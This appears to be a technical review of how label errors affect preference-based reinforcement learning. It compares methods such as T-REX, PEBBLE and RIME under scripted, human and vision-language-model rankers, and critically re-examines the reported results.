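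The biggest limitation of these tests is that scripted rankers may not behave like people. The same benchmark reward determines both the rankings and the policy's score, so the tests can't show what happens when a ranker wants something else. The experimenter also chooses the form of the errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single scripted teacher matches real behaviour, and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* warns against treating human and scripted labels as interchangeable. The RiverSwim experiments also showed that more noise doesn't always lower the score.

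### Early results

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) includes an early test of noisy rankings. Its method, T-REX, fits a reward network to a few ranked recordings of mediocre behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward without asking for more labels.

On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, the ranking contained nine recordings. With the correct ranking, the robot trained with T-REX travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 in the best recording and 15.9 for a policy trained on the true reward. Brown and colleagues then randomly swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking and measured the share of pairs in the wrong order. In averages over nine runs per noise level, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs, and its performance declined gradually beyond that.

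Nine recordings form 36 pairs, so 15% is only five or six pairs. Swapping neighbours in the ranking also produces mild errors, because the wrong pairs are mostly recordings of similar quality. Moving the best recording to the bottom takes eight swaps. Reversing 15% of the pairs at random would be a harsher test.

Brown and colleagues also tried a ranking that doesn't require anyone to judge the recordings. The recordings came from an agent at successive stages of its training, so they ranked later ones higher. Across eight combinations of robot and recordings, this ranking gave a better policy than the true ranking in four and a worse one in the other four. On the nine Hopper recordings, the distance travelled fell from 15.1 with the true ranking to 10.7 with the time-based one.

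To test T-REX on human ranking errors, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of video game recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Six workers judged each pair, and T-REX learned from the most common answer. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" was the most common answer, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs per game. In the table, "wrong labels" is the share of the remaining pairs whose label contradicts the game score, and each T-REX score comes from the best of three training runs.

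| Game | Wrong labels | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 15% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 20% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 20% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 22% | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Q*bert | 24% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 37% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 41% | 84 | 587 | 0 |

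With human labels, T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. The label error rate alone predicts the outcome poorly. Pong and Seaquest had the same rate, but T-REX dropped below the best recording only in Pong. Its performance on Beam Rider did not drop with 37% of the labels wrong, while on Hero it failed even with the true ranking.

Majority voting should have removed most independent mistakes. If each worker were right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on about 91% of the pairs it decided. The workers on Enduro and Beam Rider therefore either were close to guessing at random or made the same mistakes. Brown and colleagues suspected that some workers clicked at random and called the measured accuracy a worst case.

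In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with a newer implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with the mistake teacher, which flips 10% of labels, and with the stochastic teacher. Lee and colleagues charted the scores but gave no numbers for the size of the drop. In later tests by Cheng and colleagues, flipping 10% of labels reduced PEBBLE's return on two-legged walking by about 15%.

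Two of B-Pref's imperfect teachers led to better performance than the error-free one on four-legged walking, a hard task. One skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and the other called close pairs equal. A ranker who declines to choose between similar clips can therefore be more useful than one who always picks the better clip. This may partly explain why guessing on such pairs hurts performance.

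### Errors that depend on the trajectories

Li and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of error types. They used three locomotion tasks (two-legged walking, running and four-legged walking) and three robot-arm tasks (hammering, sweeping a ball into a hole and pressing a button). A script compared the true returns without error, and they then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels according to the noise models described earlier. Each setting had five runs. They tested RIME, which filters labels, against three methods that use labels as given:

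- PEBBLE, on which the other three methods build.
- RUNE, which adds a bonus for exploring where its reward models disagree.
- SURF, which uses its reward model to label extra pairs.

The table shows the final return averaged over the three locomotion tasks, with RIME's result first and PEBBLE's second. The maximum return is about 1,000. The last three rows combine margin noise with another type of noise.

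| Where the errors fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform flips) | 692 / 589 | 505 / 441 | 383 / 377 | 177 / 153 |
| Similar trajectories | 602 / 535 | 501 / 431 | 371 / 299 | 240 / 146 |
| Similar encodings | 629 / 522 | 554 / 443 | 420 / 290 | 146 / 174 |
| Different joint torques | 705 / 541 | 579 / 472 | 427 / 214 | 164 / 100 |
| Pairs the model rates as close (margin) | 642 / 588 | 490 / 440 | 292 / 249 | 79 / 167 |
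| Margin and similar trajectories | 550 / 598 | 466 / 442 | 273 / 353 | 87 / 173 |
| Margin and similar encodings | 640 / 539 | 473 / 488 | 283 / 323 | 152 / 185 |
| Margin and different joint torques | 576 / 514 | 456 / 403 | 290 / 241 | 76 / 76 |

The standard deviation across runs was often 100 to 200 points for a single task, so differences under roughly 100 points in the table could be chance. Scores fell by much more than that as the error rate rose. Under uniform flips, RIME and PEBBLE each scored about a quarter lower at a 20% error rate than at 10%, and about three quarters lower at 40%. RUNE was close to PEBBLE, falling from 590 to 158. SURF was the weakest, falling from 438 to 133 by 30%. Li and colleagues suggest that SURF amplifies errors because it trains on labels from a reward model that learned from wrong labels.

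RIME usually did worse with errors that depended on the trajectories than with uniform flips. Across the locomotion tasks and error rates, its final return was lower in 65 of 96 comparisons, which include an adversarial error type discussed below. But errors on pairs with different torques often did less harm than uniform flips. Li and colleagues think RIME can spot these errors because they share a visible feature. The difference was larger in the robot-arm tasks, where the feature was how far the hand moved. With 40% of labels reversed, RIME's return on the button task was 2,907 with these errors and 1,238 with uniform flips.

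The mixtures did the most damage, but the comparison favored them. For the mixture with torques, Li and colleagues tried several weights for each task and error rate and reported the "optimum", presumably the most harmful one. Each weight's average came from five noisy runs, so picking the lowest average exaggerates the harm.

### Where the robust method loses

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without denoising outperform RIME in most settings. They compare RIME with the best of three other methods in each setting, so it would miss first place 75% of the time even if all four were equally good. They report that RIME was not the best in 94% of settings on running, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking, but the mean final returns in their tables give 81%, 50% and 28%.

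Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher mean in 62 of 96 locomotion settings and in 51 of the 60 robot-arm settings that both methods share. The evidence therefore doesn't support the view that filtering usually hurts. It does show that filtering fails badly on some combinations of task and error type. On the running task, RIME lost to PEBBLE in 19 of 32 settings. With 40% margin noise it scored 2, while PEBBLE scored 188 and RUNE 211. Hammering shows the clearest reversal (RIME before PEBBLE again):

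| Errors on the hammer task | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 4,058 / 2,478 | 2,616 / 1,608 | 2,391 / 437 | 972 / 468 |
| Similar trajectories | 1,378 / 2,002 | 1,066 / 2,023 | 851 / 599 | 732 / 499 |
| Margin and similar trajectories | 1,748 / 1,925 | 954 / 2,129 | 821 / 1,584 | 754 / 641 |

RIME scored lower when 10% of labels were wrong and the errors fell on similar trajectories than when 30% were wrong at random. PEBBLE was much less sensitive to where the errors fell at the 10% rate. A method that far outperforms another under random errors can therefore lose its whole advantage when the same number of errors is concentrated on similar pairs.

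Li and colleagues also tested a fix that requires knowing in advance what type of errors the ranker makes, which they acknowledge is a strict assumption. On two-legged walking with errors on similar trajectories, they trained only on the least similar pairs. When the method was given the error rate and dropped that share of pairs, it consistently beat RIME. Without the error rate, it kept only the least similar half and still beat RIME at error rates of 30% and 40%.

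### The trouble with margin noise

Margin noise reverses the labels on the pairs whose two trajectories get the most similar scores from the learner's current reward model. Two methods tested at "20% margin noise" therefore receive wrong labels on different pairs, and those pairs change as each model learns. A comparison between RIME and PEBBLE under this noise doesn't hold the ranker fixed.

Margin noise can also produce preferences that no reward fits. Suppose the reward model is accurate, three walks cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the script reverses every pair with a gap below 1.5. The resulting labels rank the 1-metre walk above the 2-metre walk, the 2-metre walk above the 3-metre walk, and the 3-metre walk above the 1-metre walk. A person who guessed on the close pairs would produce this cycle only a quarter of the time.

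Margin noise is also hard to detect for filters that rely on the reward model. When the model rates two clips as equal, either label has a loss of about 0.69. RIME's threshold settled near 0.97 on two-legged walking, so its filter keeps such labels whether they are right or wrong. Yet RIME did better on this task under margin noise than under uniform flips at error rates of 10% to 30%. If the pairs really are close, reversing their labels may do little harm. On the running task, RIME's return was 182 under 30% margin noise, compared with 473 under uniform flips, perhaps because the model rated very different clips as equal. The harm depends on how wrong the learner already is, so the error rate alone doesn't measure how hard the test is.

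The adversarial test by Li and colleagues places errors where the model already favours the wrong answer, which requires knowing the true returns. This hurt RIME badly on the robot-arm tasks. With 30% of labels reversed, its return on the button task was 714, compared with 2,782 under uniform flips. But on two-legged walking, RIME did better than under uniform flips at all four error rates. A label that matches the model's prediction barely changes the model, which may be why these errors were sometimes less harmful than uniform flips.

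### Comparing two studies of the same task

Li and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' code and setup, so their uniform-flip results can serve as a partial replication. The table compares final returns with 30% of labels flipped. On two-legged walking, both studies gave RIME 1,000 labels.

| Task at 30% uniform flips | RIME, Cheng and colleagues | RIME, Li and colleagues | PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues | PEBBLE, Li and colleagues |
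|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 741 | 363 | 431 | 535 |
| Four-legged walking | 301 | 313 | 125 | 130 |

The four-legged results agree closely, and RIME's advantage there looks real. On two-legged walking, the second study reversed the order of the methods. RIME averaged less than half its original score, a gap of nearly five standard errors based on the spread of Li and colleagues' five runs. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but nothing in the two setups clearly explains it. On the running task, Li and colleagues found no difference between the methods at 10% to 30% flips (560 for RIME and 562 for PEBBLE on average), as Cheng and colleagues had.

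Other results don't belong in such a table. T-REX's 15% is the share of wrongly ordered pairs in one ranking of nine recordings, and T-REX never requests new labels. Li and colleagues measured performance on robot-arm tasks by return, while Cheng and colleagues used success rate. TREND used expert demonstrations to get its results with 40% of labels flipped, and the other methods didn't receive any.

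### Language models as rankers

Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a vision-language model, as rankers. The models labelled images from the pole-balancing task and a task in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal. They could decline to choose, and the learner ignored those pairs. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained policies on labels with the same share flipped uniformly at random. Higher returns are better. The two larger models have only one run each.

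| Task and model size (billions of parameters) | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform flips at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole balancing, 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole balancing, 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Ball into goal, 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Ball into goal, 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Ball into goal, 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

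The smallest model's errors on pole balancing did far less harm than random flips. In four of the other five rows, the model's labels gave a lower return than random flips, but these are single runs, so the difference may be due to chance. None of the policies solved the ball task. In one image the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. The model could repeat this kind of mistake on every similar image, and asking it again wouldn't correct it.

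Li and colleagues conclude that these errors resemble their simulated noise on similar trajectories. The two are alike in which pairs are wrong, but their effects on learning can be opposite. On hammering, errors on similar pairs hurt RIME more than uniform flips did, while on pole balancing they hurt the learner far less. This is probably because the simulated noise reverses the most similar pairs every time, while a model may only guess on them.

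### When people disagree with the benchmark

Scripted tests usually stop at a 40% flip rate, because labels flipped at random half the time carry no information. Human labels can disagree with the benchmark reward more often than that. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement in 60% and 55% of cases on two datasets for a simulated robot hand that turns a pen.

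Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by flipping scripted labels on four tasks for a four-legged robot, with a fixed dataset, 2,000 labelled pairs and five runs. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns a general representation of behaviour from unlabelled recordings, then uses the labels to find the task within it. Its performance fell gradually as the flip rate rose to 20%, but still exceeded that of the best competing method. On a two-legged robot, its performance barely changed until the flip rate reached 20%. Near 50%, both FB-PbRL and the only other method tested over this wider range got worse, and the gap between them narrowed. Yang and colleagues infer that label quality mainly limits their method on the pen task.

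That inference assumes the human disagreements are random flips, which can't explain the pen results. If 60% of labels were reversed at random, most labels on every pair would favour the worse clip, and a learner that fitted them well would aim for bad behaviour. But FB-PbRL scored 70 on the dataset with 60% disagreement and 89 on the one with 55%, while LiRE, which learns from ranked lists, scored 4.5 and 14.4.

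There are at least two other explanations. One is that the policy learned little from the labels. For the pen task, Yang and colleagues added a component that imitates the recorded behaviour, and imitation alone may score decently when the recordings are good. For their main tests, they also avoided a popular family of offline datasets because cautious learners are known to do well on them even with wrong rewards. The other explanation is that the labels are informative, but about a different goal from the benchmark's. People might judge a clip by whether the pen ends up in the right position, while the benchmark adds up a reward at every step. Experiments by Knox and colleagues suggest that people often judge clips by something other than their return, and the students who taught a simulated robot to do backflips may have done so too.

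A disagreement rate above 50% favours the second explanation, since carelessness alone can't push the expected rate past 50%. How strongly it does so depends on the sample size. With 100 labels, 60% would be two standard errors above one half, and 55% only one. The rate also doesn't measure the differences in return between the clips. If most contradictions involve clips with nearly equal returns, they matter little, whatever their cause.

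Researchers could separate error from preference with data that these studies didn't collect. If they showed the same pair of trajectories to the same person twice, careless mistakes would often change between answers, while choices that reflect a different goal would stay the same. Agreement between people helps less, because they can share a misunderstanding of the task as easily as a preference. The most direct check is to ask the rankers to compare the finished policies. If they consistently prefer a policy with a lower benchmark return, the benchmark is the wrong score for that test, and some of the labels treated as errors were correct.
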